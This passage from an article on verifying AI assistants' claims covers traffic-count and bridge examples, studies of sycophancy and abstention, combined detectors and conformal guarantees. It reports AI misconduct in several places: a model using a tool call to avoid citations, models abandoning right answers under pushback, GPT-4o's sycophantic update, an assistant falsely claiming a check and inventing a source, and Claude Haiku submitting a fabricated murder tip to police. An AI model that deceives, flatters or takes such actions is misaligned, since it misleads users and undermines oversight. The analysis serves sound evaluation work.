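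The runs were harder than usual because the researchers had removed those on which four models agreed. Stronger models have also come out since. Showing the models one step at a time raised the average for three of them from 24.3 to 36.6 percent, but used nearly three times as many input tokens. Even so, a fixed rule is better for anything software can compare exactly, such as a count or a counter's number.

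### Real results and wrong conclusions

All these methods can confirm that a tool ran and that the answer repeats its output, and the conclusion can still be wrong.

A passing test may test the wrong thing. Suppose the client wants cyclists excluded, but the assistant takes "vehicles" to include bicycles. If the assistant writes both the script and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding. The trace then correctly records a pass, but the count is too high. Someone who knows what the client asked for should write at least one expected result by hand, such as a count of ten for a file with ten cars and three bicycles.

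A sensor may be broken. If the counter gets stuck and sends the same number every 15 minutes, the week will still have all 672 readings. The claim "It shows no gaps" is then true and its receipt is valid, but the data are worthless. In Basu's test, 98.7 percent of the claims with the highest trust rating were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool's output was wrong. Those outputs were simulated, so the figure doesn't measure how often real sensors fail. To catch a stuck counter, an operator can look for readings that never change, compare the counter with another one nearby, or have someone count vehicles for an hour.

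The result may also be out of date by the time anyone relies on it. If the assistant queries the counter on Wednesday and sends the note on Friday, it has not checked the last two days of readings. The time on the receipt makes this easy to detect, and the assistant can run the query again just before sending the note.

A tool call can appear in the trace without supporting anything in the answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that only influence it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours found in GPT-5.1. Such a call would presumably satisfy a rule that only requires some tool call before each answer. The rule should specify the tool and the arguments that the claim needs.

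Interpretation is the hardest part to automate. Many temporary traffic counters use a rubber tube across the road, which counts axles, not vehicles. A count of 4,960 axles means 2,480 vehicles if every vehicle has two axles. But if a tenth are lorries with four axles, the average is 2.2 axles per vehicle, and the true count is about 2,255. The counter works, the receipt is valid and the assistant has divided by two correctly, but the note overstates the traffic by 10 percent.

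## What user feedback can and cannot correct

People know many things that no document or tool records. Someone who drives on a road every day might notice at once that a traffic count is too high, while a trace can't show that a tenth of the vehicles there are four-axle lorries. But people also challenge correct answers and approve wrong ones, so the value of their feedback depends heavily on its form.

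A user can supply facts that only they know, correct a claim with evidence, express doubt without giving a reason (such as "Are you sure?"), or give ratings that developers later use in training. Feedback is evidence against a claim only to the extent that users are more likely to give it when the claim is wrong than when it is right.

### "As you asked, cyclists are excluded"

Only the client or the client's messages can confirm what the client asked for, and even the messages may be ambiguous. Suppose the client wrote, "We only need vehicle numbers," and the assistant assumed that this excluded cyclists, then presented the exclusion as the client's instruction. A check that looks for a message about vehicles would accept this claim, but the client may count bicycles as vehicles, as many traffic laws do.

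The client's answer settles what they want now. If they misremember what they wrote last month, that message is better evidence of what they asked for than their answer is.

### Asking before writing

People in conversation use questions and acknowledgements to establish that they mean the same thing, which Clark and Brennan call *grounding*. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model does this. GPT-3.5 wrote the supporter's, teacher's or fundraiser's turns in 300 human conversations about emotional support, language lessons and charity donations, working from the same preceding text. The model's turns were 77.5 percent less likely than the human turns to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the language lessons, teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8 percent of turns and the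 model in 0.6 percent. In the other two settings the model never asked one. Experiments on other models suggested that training on human preferences makes these questions and acknowledgements rarer.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users sought clarification three times as often as the models did and asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns, compared with 3 percent in a dataset where a person played the assistant. The tasks differed between the datasets, and the human assistants asked clarifying questions no more often than the models, so the number of questions can't explain the whole gap.

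Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In the ChatGPT logs, 12 percent of opening turns dealt with a misunderstanding, compared with 30 percent of turns that followed a turn dealing with one.

The same researchers built a test from 1,740 opening requests. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a question in only 2.2 percent of the cases that called for one, and correctly went ahead without asking in 96 percent of the cases that didn't. A separate model that predicted when to ask raised the overall score of Llama 3.1 8B to 54 percent, compared with an average of 23 percent for the unaided models. Newer models may ask more often, but more questions aren't always better. In the 2023 experiments, a prompt designed to encourage grounding made GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions in 42 percent of emotional-support turns, compared with 28 percent for human supporters.

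For the traffic note, the assistant need only ask, "Should the count include bicycles, or only motor vehicles?" If the client replies, "Include them, we're planning a cycle lane," the assistant can drop its assumption before it affects any figures. If the client wants only motor vehicles, that reply supports the sentence about cyclists.

If there is a one-in-five chance that the assistant has misunderstood, and redoing the note takes two hours, going ahead without asking adds an average of 24 minutes of rework. Answering a question takes the client about one minute. If nobody is available to answer, the assistant can write, "I have assumed that you want motor vehicles only," which is true and invites a correction.

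### Corrections with evidence

A user who thinks an answer is wrong can say so, give another answer, or do both. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested which of the two changes the model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right, and Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

| User's next message | Wrong answers fixed, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
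|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Calls the answer wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| Calls it wrong and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives the right answer without calling the model wrong | 57 | 10 |
| Gives a wrong answer without calling the model wrong | 1 | 77 |

Tran attributes at least 80 percent of the 15 losses in the third row to the answer-matching software. The other results show the model mostly adopting whatever answer the user supplied. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in three other small models. When an objection also named an answer, the share of replies matching the user's answer rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. A correction is therefore only as reliable as the user's knowledge, and someone still has to check it.

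Evidence helps when it contains the answer. Tran took errors that had persisted when the question was repeated and gave four models one retrieved sentence about each. A sentence containing the answer fixed 67 to 76 percent of the errors, while one without it fixed at most 12 percent and could also make models abandon up to 70 percent of their correct answers. A client who wants to correct the bridge's opening year is therefore more likely to succeed by pasting a passage that gives the year than by pasting another passage about the bridge.

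How the software presents the evidence also matters. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four open models a note that supported the right answer. When the note was labelled as a reference, the models corrected 54 to 64 percent of wrong answers, depending on the model. When the same text began with "I think", as if it were the user's own opinion, they corrected 40 to 56 percent. Software should label a user's document as a document when passing it to the model, and include its source.

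### "Are you sure?"

Models often change their answers when a user expresses doubt without giving any evidence. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies. A simulated user challenged every answer, right or wrong, with one of five messages, and the researchers compared the model's final answer with its first.

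Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The wording made a large difference. When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 27 percent of their answers and accuracy fell by 8 points. When told "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 57 percent and accuracy fell by 23 points.

When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 36 percent of their wrong answers and 25 percent of their right ones, so the changes weren't completely random. But a model that starts at 75 percent accuracy has three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so at those rates it would abandon about 19 right answers per 100 questions and change only 9 wrong ones, some of them to other wrong answers.

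Later models vary widely. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged each answer in two separate ways. The table shows how many answers were right.

| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
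| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 lost 72 right answers after the milder challenge and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood that challenge but lost 93 right answers after the blunter one. A test with one wording therefore poorly predicts how a model will respond to another wording, and an operator should repeat the test for each new model.

Some of this instability may come from short replies. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that self-correction outweighed caving in most settings when the models had room to finish reasoning after a bare challenge. The user added no information, so the improvement came from the model's review of its own answer, which the challenge prompted.

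Real users' doubt is also weak evidence of an error. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether assistants' positions were correct. When an assistant disagreed with a user, the user pushed back 19.3 percent of the time if the assistant was right and 23.8 percent if it was wrong. Pushback therefore multiplies the odds of an error by only about 1.2. If 20 percent of such answers are wrong, an answer that draws pushback has about a 24 percent chance of being wrong. With a different judge's labels on a smaller sample, the multiplier was about 1.9, which would raise that chance to 33 percent.

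So pushback can justify rechecking a claim, but it rarely justifies changing the answer. The assistant can search again, query the counter again or ask the user what seems wrong. Any of these could provide evidence that the user's doubt does not.

### When agreement means nothing

Suppose a client half-remembers that the bridge opened in 1934, suggests that year, and the assistant agrees. The agreement is evidence for 1934 only if the assistant accepts right suggestions more often than wrong ones. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measure this as

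selectivity = U − F

U is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after a right suggestion, and F is the share of right answers it abandons after a wrong one. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o had a U of 79.9 percent and an F of 8.3 percent, so its selectivity (U minus F) was 71.6 points. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, followed every suggestion, so both shares were 100 percent and its selectivity was zero.

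A model like SmolLM3-3B would have agreed just as readily with 1932, so its agreement is no evidence for 1934. The client learns nothing but may become more confident. The final answer is only as accurate as the client's memory, and whatever the model had learned about the bridge no longer affects it.

The problem is even worse when a model yields to every bare challenge, meaning an objection that offers no alternative answer. The model then has to produce a new answer itself, and if its first answer was right, changing it can only make it worse. Because the model changes its answer whenever the user objects, and objections are only weakly related to the truth, the feedback adds noise instead of serving as an external check. Ordinary truth probes often miss sycophantic errors too, so an operator can't rely on an internal check to catch them.

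A model that never changes its answer also has zero selectivity, and training against yielding can push a model toward this. Ma and colleagues tried such training on four models and four question sets. It reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became less likely, by at least one of two measures, to accept real evidence.

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) found the same trade-off on clinical questions. One training method produced a model that accepted 98 percent of valid corrections but responded correctly in only 36 percent of all cases, counting those where it should have kept its original answer. Another method produced a model that accepted 60 percent of corrections and responded correctly in 90 percent of cases. Some published sycophancy scores hide this difference because they count justified corrections and capitulations alike, as *FIGS*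 (2026) points out. An operator needs to measure both U and F.

### Ratings reward what users believe

Most readers of the traffic note can't tell that the 2019 journal article is invented, so they are about as likely to give the note a thumbs-up as they would be if the article existed. Their approval therefore isn't evidence that it does. A note that admits the assistant found no source for the load figures may well get lower ratings, and training on those ratings would then reward the invention. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters, and the models trained on their judgments, favour agreeable answers over correct ones.

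In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the account doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

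OpenAI's tests before launch relied partly on the same kind of signal. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

Ratings can still be useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though it doesn't show which claim was wrong or whether the user just disliked the tone. Timing also matters. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A client who rates the note a month later, after an engineer has tried to use the load figures, can judge it much better.

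Sycophancy is still a problem. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The questions people ask in such conversations often have no single right answer, so these figures don't measure how often Claude made false claims.

### What people need to see to catch an error

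The expert testers at OpenAI noticed a problem that the automated evaluations had missed. People with direct access to the facts can likewise notice errors in individual claims. The client may know that the council closed the bridge on Thursday, and a site engineer can see that the counter's rubber tube has come loose. Searches, tools and probes can't find these facts if nobody has recorded them.

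That access helps only if people use it. Nee and colleagues cite a systematic review of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept incorrect automated advice, which links it to trust, workload and the design of the interface. A polished note with two thumb buttons gives a busy client little reason to question any particular sentence. A better interface would show:

- the client's own message beside "As you asked", or the word "assumed" if no such message exists
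- the passage in the article that contains the load figures, and not just the title
- the counter's number and location, the time of the reading, and the raw count of 4,960 axles next to the figure of 2,480 vehicles
- anything missing, such as Thursday's file
- a way to correct a single claim, with space for the right value and its source

Each claim should go to someone who can judge it. The client can confirm what they asked for but may not know how the counter works. An engineer who sees the axle count can notice that the assistant divided it by two and change the divisor to 2.2. The software can then recalculate every figure that depends on the divisor, so the daily count becomes 2,255 and the figure after a 15 percent rise falls from 2,852 to about 2,593.

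## Combining checks and deciding whether to release, revise or withhold

An engineer can't look at every sentence an assistant writes, and most sentences don't need it. An operator therefore needs a procedure that sends each claim to a suitable check and turns the results into a decision:

1. Sort the claims by what could settle them. A sum goes to a calculator, a claim about a tool call to the trace, and a claim about the client's wishes to the client's messages.
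2. Run the cheap checks on every claim. These might be a probe, a few repeated samples or an automatic comparison with the trace.
3. Send a claim to a more expensive external check if a cheap check flags it, or if an error would do serious harm.
4. Release the claim, correct it, mark it as uncertain, ask someone about it, or withhold it.

Sorting the claims comes first because an internal check can't confirm facts the model couldn't have learned, such as this week's counter data. A corrected claim goes back to the first step, along with any claim that depends on it.

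### How sure is sure enough

The last step needs a threshold. Suppose that releasing a right claim is worth 1 point, releasing a wrong one costs c points, and withholding scores 0. If the claim is right with probability p, releasing it is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold for releasing an answer is 50 percent confidence. If it does 9 times as much harm, the threshold is 90 percent, and at 99 times it is 99 percent.

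Kalai and colleagues propose a benchmark scoring rule that applies the same relationship in reverse, starting with a threshold and deriving the penalty. They tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and they deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. Substituting c = t/(1 − t) into the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (their 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula). They state the threshold in the question because the real harm of an error varies too much between applications for a shared benchmark to capture. An operator has only one application to consider, so estimating c directly is more realistic.

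Marking a claim as uncertain is a middle option between withholding it and stating it plainly. Suppose c is 9, and a hedged claim earns 0.6 points if right and loses 1 point if wrong. Withholding is then best if the claim has less than a 62.5 percent chance of being right, hedging is best from there to about 95 percent, and a plain statement is best above that. These values assume that the reader notices the hedge. If the client copies the figure into a spreadsheet without the hedge, an error loses the full 9 points.

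All of this requires p to be a real probability. A probe score of 0.9 doesn't mean nine in ten such claims are fabricated, and a model's stated confidence can be just as misleading. An operator can find out what a score means by checking a few hundred claims from their own work by hand and counting how many are right at each score level.

### A thousand claims

In an illustrative case, an assistant writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are confabulated and wrong. An internal check catches 70 percent of the confabulations and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound claims, rates close to those Obeso and colleagues measured for their best probe on long answers. It flags 35 confabulations and 95 of the 950 sound claims, so only 27 percent of its flags are right. An operator who deleted every flagged claim would lose almost three sound claims for each confabulation removed.

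The 870 claims that pass include 15 confabulations. A pass therefore raises the chance that a claim is right from 95 to 98.3 percent, and a flag lowers it to 73 percent. If the operator requires at least a 90 percent chance that a claim is right before releasing it, they can release the claims that pass and look up the others. If they require 99 percent, every claim needs an external check, including those that pass.

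Suppose an external lookup catches 95 percent of the confabulations it examines. If the operator uses it only on the 130 flagged claims, it catches about 33 confabulations and leaves about 17, including 15 that the internal check never flagged. If the operator looks up all 1,000 claims, 2.5 remain on average.

Those extra 870 lookups find about 14 more confabulations, or one in every 61 claims, compared with one in every 4 among the flagged claims. They are worth running if missing one confabulation is worse than paying for 61 lookups. They also raise more false alarms. If the lookup fails to find support for 5 percent of sound claims, checking everything casts doubt on about 48 of them, compared with 5 when the operator checks only the flagged claims.

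The same check gives very different results when confabulations are rarer or more common:

| Confabulations per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are right | Share of passing claims that are confabulations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 64% | 7.7% |

One assistant can fall into all three rows, perhaps with famous dates in the top row and references to specialist articles in the bottom one, so it makes sense to estimate the rate separately for each type of claim. This requires checking some of the claims that pass, because any confabulations the check misses are among them. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 1.7 percent of passing claims are confabulations, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 18 percent of the time.

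### When two checks miss the same errors

Adding a second internal check looks like an easy way to catch more. If two checks each miss 30 percent of confabulations and their errors are independent, they both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. In general,

share that both miss = 0.3 × (share of the first check's misses that the second also misses)

If the second check also misses 60 percent of what the first one missed, 18 percent get past both.

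Two checks can make dependent errors without influencing each other, because some confabulations are harder to catch than others. Suppose 10 of the 50 confabulations are self-consistent errors and the other 40 vary from sample to sample. Two internal checks each miss 90 percent of the self-consistent errors and 15 percent of the varying ones. Each then misses 9 + 6 = 15 of the 50, which is 30 percent. Even if pure chance decides which errors of each type a check misses, the number that both miss is

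10 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.15² = 8.1 + 0.9 = 9

In an example with 50 errors, two internal checks that each miss 30 percent together miss 9 errors, or 18 percent. That is twice the 9 percent predicted by multiplying their miss rates, and nearly all of the missed errors are self-consistent. Adding a third internal check of the same kind would still leave about 7 errors, when multiplication predicts between 1 and 2. Pairing one internal check with an external check that misses 30 percent of self-consistent errors and 30 percent of the rest would leave an average of 4.5 errors, which matches the predicted 9 percent.

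The second check also adds false positives. If each check has a false positive rate of 10 percent, their false positives are independent, and the operator acts whenever either check flags something, the combined rate is 19 percent. To find out how often two checks miss the same confabulations, an operator can run both on a set of known confabulations and count how many neither catches.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that shows how badly overlapping checks can fail. It blocks an answer when

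S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

is above 0.55. A is the share of three samples that agree, P measures how well the answer survives a rephrasing of the question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents. On ten questions where two sources contradicted each other, the gate let GPT-4o answer seven when it should have abstained. The model had picked one source and stuck to it, so its answers were consistent, stable and full of words from the documents. None of the three measures compares the sources with each other.

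A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient caught all ten of these cases, but it also made GPT-4o decline one of ten answerable questions. Weaker models followed it less reliably. In a separate test with no documents, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 of 100 questions, while the gate blocked at least 98 for every model. That test counted every answer as a hallucination, even correct ones from memory, so it shows that the gate can block answers but not whether it blocks the ones it should. The percentages are rough because the main experiment had only 50 questions and used older OpenAI models, but the overlap between the three measures would exist in any model.

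### Fourteen methods on persistent errors

Kim and colleagues tested 14 published detection and correction methods on wrong answers that they had sorted by type. The hardest type is the persistent confident error, which rephrasing never corrects.

Letting the model say "I don't know" removed about nine in ten of these errors, but an operator should expect a somewhat smaller effect. A question no longer counted as one of these errors if the model admitted doubt under any of the tested prompts, while a deployed assistant normally runs with only one prompt.

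The errors that remained were harder to detect. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty missed an average of 50 percent of them, compared with 34 percent of persistent errors before the model had permission to express doubt. This makes sense because the model asserts the remaining errors even when it is free not to. But there were few of these errors, and results varied widely between methods, so the average is a poor guide to any particular method.

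The same seven methods gave their highest suspicion scores to answers in the uncertain category, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucinations. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark partly by flagging cases where the model would have expressed doubt if asked differently. Signals from the model's activations worked best for detecting persistent errors, because the wording of those answers shows no doubt.

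The gap between the two kinds of error was even wider for correction. The uncertainty-based methods fixed about 30 percent of the errors that some rephrasing could also fix, but only 2 to 4 percent of the persistent ones. Only methods that added outside knowledge corrected a clear share of persistent errors, and that share was still only about 20 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that correction depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact. Tran's experiment with retrieved sentences supports this, because sentences containing the answer fixed most errors, while other sentences fixed few.

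Kim and colleagues recommend trying several rephrasings before using retrieval, and found no such test in most papers that called for outside knowledge. This is good advice for researchers, who already have the correct answers. An operator who gets three different answers from three rephrasings knows that something is wrong but not which answer to keep, and usually has to look it up anyway.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, both small models, on short factual questions without documents. A larger model writing a long note from retrieved files may make fewer persistent errors, or different ones. The finding most likely to carry over is that uncertainty signals are weakest on errors the model makes without any sign of doubt.

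### What abstaining costs

A model that declines to answer more often also withholds more right answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned an amount that the researchers varied. When abstaining earned 0.3 points, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent of questions, and its right answers fell from 67.5 to 48 percent.

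Whether that is an improvement depends on c, the penalty for an error relative to the value of a right answer. Per 100 questions, the original model scores 67.5 − 32.5c and the trained one scores 48 − 10.3c. The trained model scores higher once c exceeds about 0.88, as it does in most professional work. But if c is 9, both models score below zero, and the operator would do better to release nothing without another check. About 82 percent of the trained model's answers are right, short of the 90 percent needed at that penalty.

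In theory, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining should make a model answer whenever it is more than 65 percent sure. In practice, the effect varied widely. With that reward, the 2-billion-parameter Granite model learned to decline every question. On open-ended mathematics problems, where it had almost never said "I don't know", it never declined after training with a mild penalty for abstaining. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but these are large. Operators should measure how often a model abstains on their own questions, whatever its training was meant to achieve.

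A system can abstain from part of a task and still complete the rest. For example, it can release a note with one unsupported citation removed, as long as nothing left in the note depends on that citation.

### Where to put the gate

A check that runs while the model is writing has to be fast, so it is usually a probe that scores each token. The probe's flags are often wrong, so the software could respond to one by pausing to run a search rather than ending the answer.

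Most external checks belong right before the text is sent, because the software then has the whole text and can compare its parts. For example, a total on page one may contradict a table on page three.

Checks before an action matter because an agent can do harm long before it writes its final report. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the content as an invented witness statement. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police didn't know about it until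 Anthropic told them in October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases found had minimal real-world impact. In the police case, the impact may have been minimal mainly because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control.

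Checks on tool use normally compare what an agent reports with what its tools returned. They would have found nothing wrong here, because the agent did submit the form and a signed receipt for the submission would have been valid. The unsupported content was in what the model sent to the tool.

A gate for outgoing actions therefore has to check the arguments of a tool call before the software runs it. For each factual statement in a form, email or database entry, the gate should look for a message, document or tool result that supports the statement. A language model has not witnessed a crime, so nothing could have supported the tip, and even a crude rule against first-person testimony might have stopped it.

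Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier checks for dangerous behaviour, not false statements, but a check on outgoing content could use the same mechanism to block false statements before release.

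The threshold formula shows why actions need higher thresholds than drafts. If a false police report does 999 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent needs to be 99.9 percent sure, and the internal check in the example above reaches only 98.3 percent. Sometimes the operator can reduce the harm instead. If the software holds each email for ten minutes before sending it, and people catch half of the errors in that time, c falls by about half. If c was 9, the threshold drops from 90 to about 82 percent.

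### Conformal guarantees

An operator may want a promise about the error rate, and not just an estimate. *Conformal* methods provide one by choosing the cut-off from labelled examples. Suppose the aim is to miss at most a share α of confabulations:

1. Collect n confabulations that people have confirmed, from the same kind of work.
2. Give each one a suspicion score, using any check.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k, where k is α × (n + 1), rounded down.
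4. Flag every new claim that scores at least that high.

With 99 examples and α = 0.10, k is 10, so the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. If nothing distinguishes a new confabulation from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all of them are ordered by score. It goes unflagged only if it ranks among the lowest ten, and the chance of that is at most 10 percent. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good the score is.

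A bad score still satisfies the guarantee, but only by flagging almost everything. With random scores, this procedure would flag about 90 percent of sound claims too. The number of examples also limits how strict the guarantee can be. With fewer than 99 known confabulations, k is zero for α = 0.01, so the procedure must flag every claim to guarantee a 1 percent miss rate.

Readers usually care about whole documents. If each claim in a 50-claim report has a 98.3 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the report is free of errors only about 42 percent of the time. A variant of the method deals with this by deleting claims until the document is probably clean:

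1. Take n documents in which people have checked every claim.
2. In each document, find the highest confidence score that the system gave to any confabulation.
3. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new document, keep only the claims with confidence above that value.

With 99 documents and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 90th value, and at most 10 percent of new documents will still contain a confabulation. But if the system was highly confident about a false claim in more than a tenth of those 99 documents, the cut-off has to be above that confidence level, which also removes most of the sound claims. Self-consistent errors are likely to cause this problem, so a conformal method needs a score that can detect them.

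The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new cases and the old ones could have come in any order. A new version of the model, a different prompt or a client in another industry can break this assumption, and the formula does not detect this. Errors in the labels also carry over into the guarantee.

The guarantee is also only an average. If citations make up a fifth of the confabulations, a 10 percent miss rate could mean 40 percent for citations and 2.5 percent for everything else. An operator who worries about citations should calibrate on citations alone. The miss rate also depends on which examples happen to be chosen for calibration. With 99 examples, the true miss rate will usually be between 5 and 16 percent, and it averages 10 percent only over many such sets.

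Finally, the first procedure bounds the share of confabulations that get through, not the share of released claims that are wrong. If 5 percent of all claims are confabulations, a check that misses a tenth of them lets through about 5 confabulations for every 1,000 claims checked. If 20 percent are confabulations, it lets through about 20.

### Deciding the five claims

Suppose the client will use the load figures in the draft traffic note to plan repairs to a bridge, and the checks on the note come back as follows.

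1. **"The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932."** *Release.* The samples agree, a newspaper archive confirms the year within seconds, and little in the note depends on it.

2. **The load figures from a 2019 journal article.** *Withhold.* The title isn't in any bibliographic database, and the journal's own contents pages for that year don't list it. The figures have no other support, and an error could lead to the wrong repairs, so they have to go along with the citation. The note should say, "I found no source for the load figures," and ask whether the client has measurements.

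3. **A 15 percent rise gives 2,852 vehicles a day.** *Correct.* The calculator confirms the sum, but the engineer's correction for lorries lowers the result to about 2,593. The note should give the new figure and state the assumption, because the share of lorries is itself an estimate.

4. **"I checked the traffic counter and it shows no gaps this week."** *Correct.* The trace contains no query, so the first half of the sentence is false. The software runs the query just before sending and gets 660 of the expected 672 readings. The sentence becomes, "I checked the traffic counter today, and three hours of readings from the past week are missing." If those hours fall in the rush hour and the daily count uses the same data, the figure in the third claim needs another look.

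5. **"As you asked, cyclists are excluded."** *Ask.* The client's message about vehicle numbers doesn't settle whether bicycles count, so the assistant should ask. If the note has to go out before the client replies, it should present the exclusion as an assumption.
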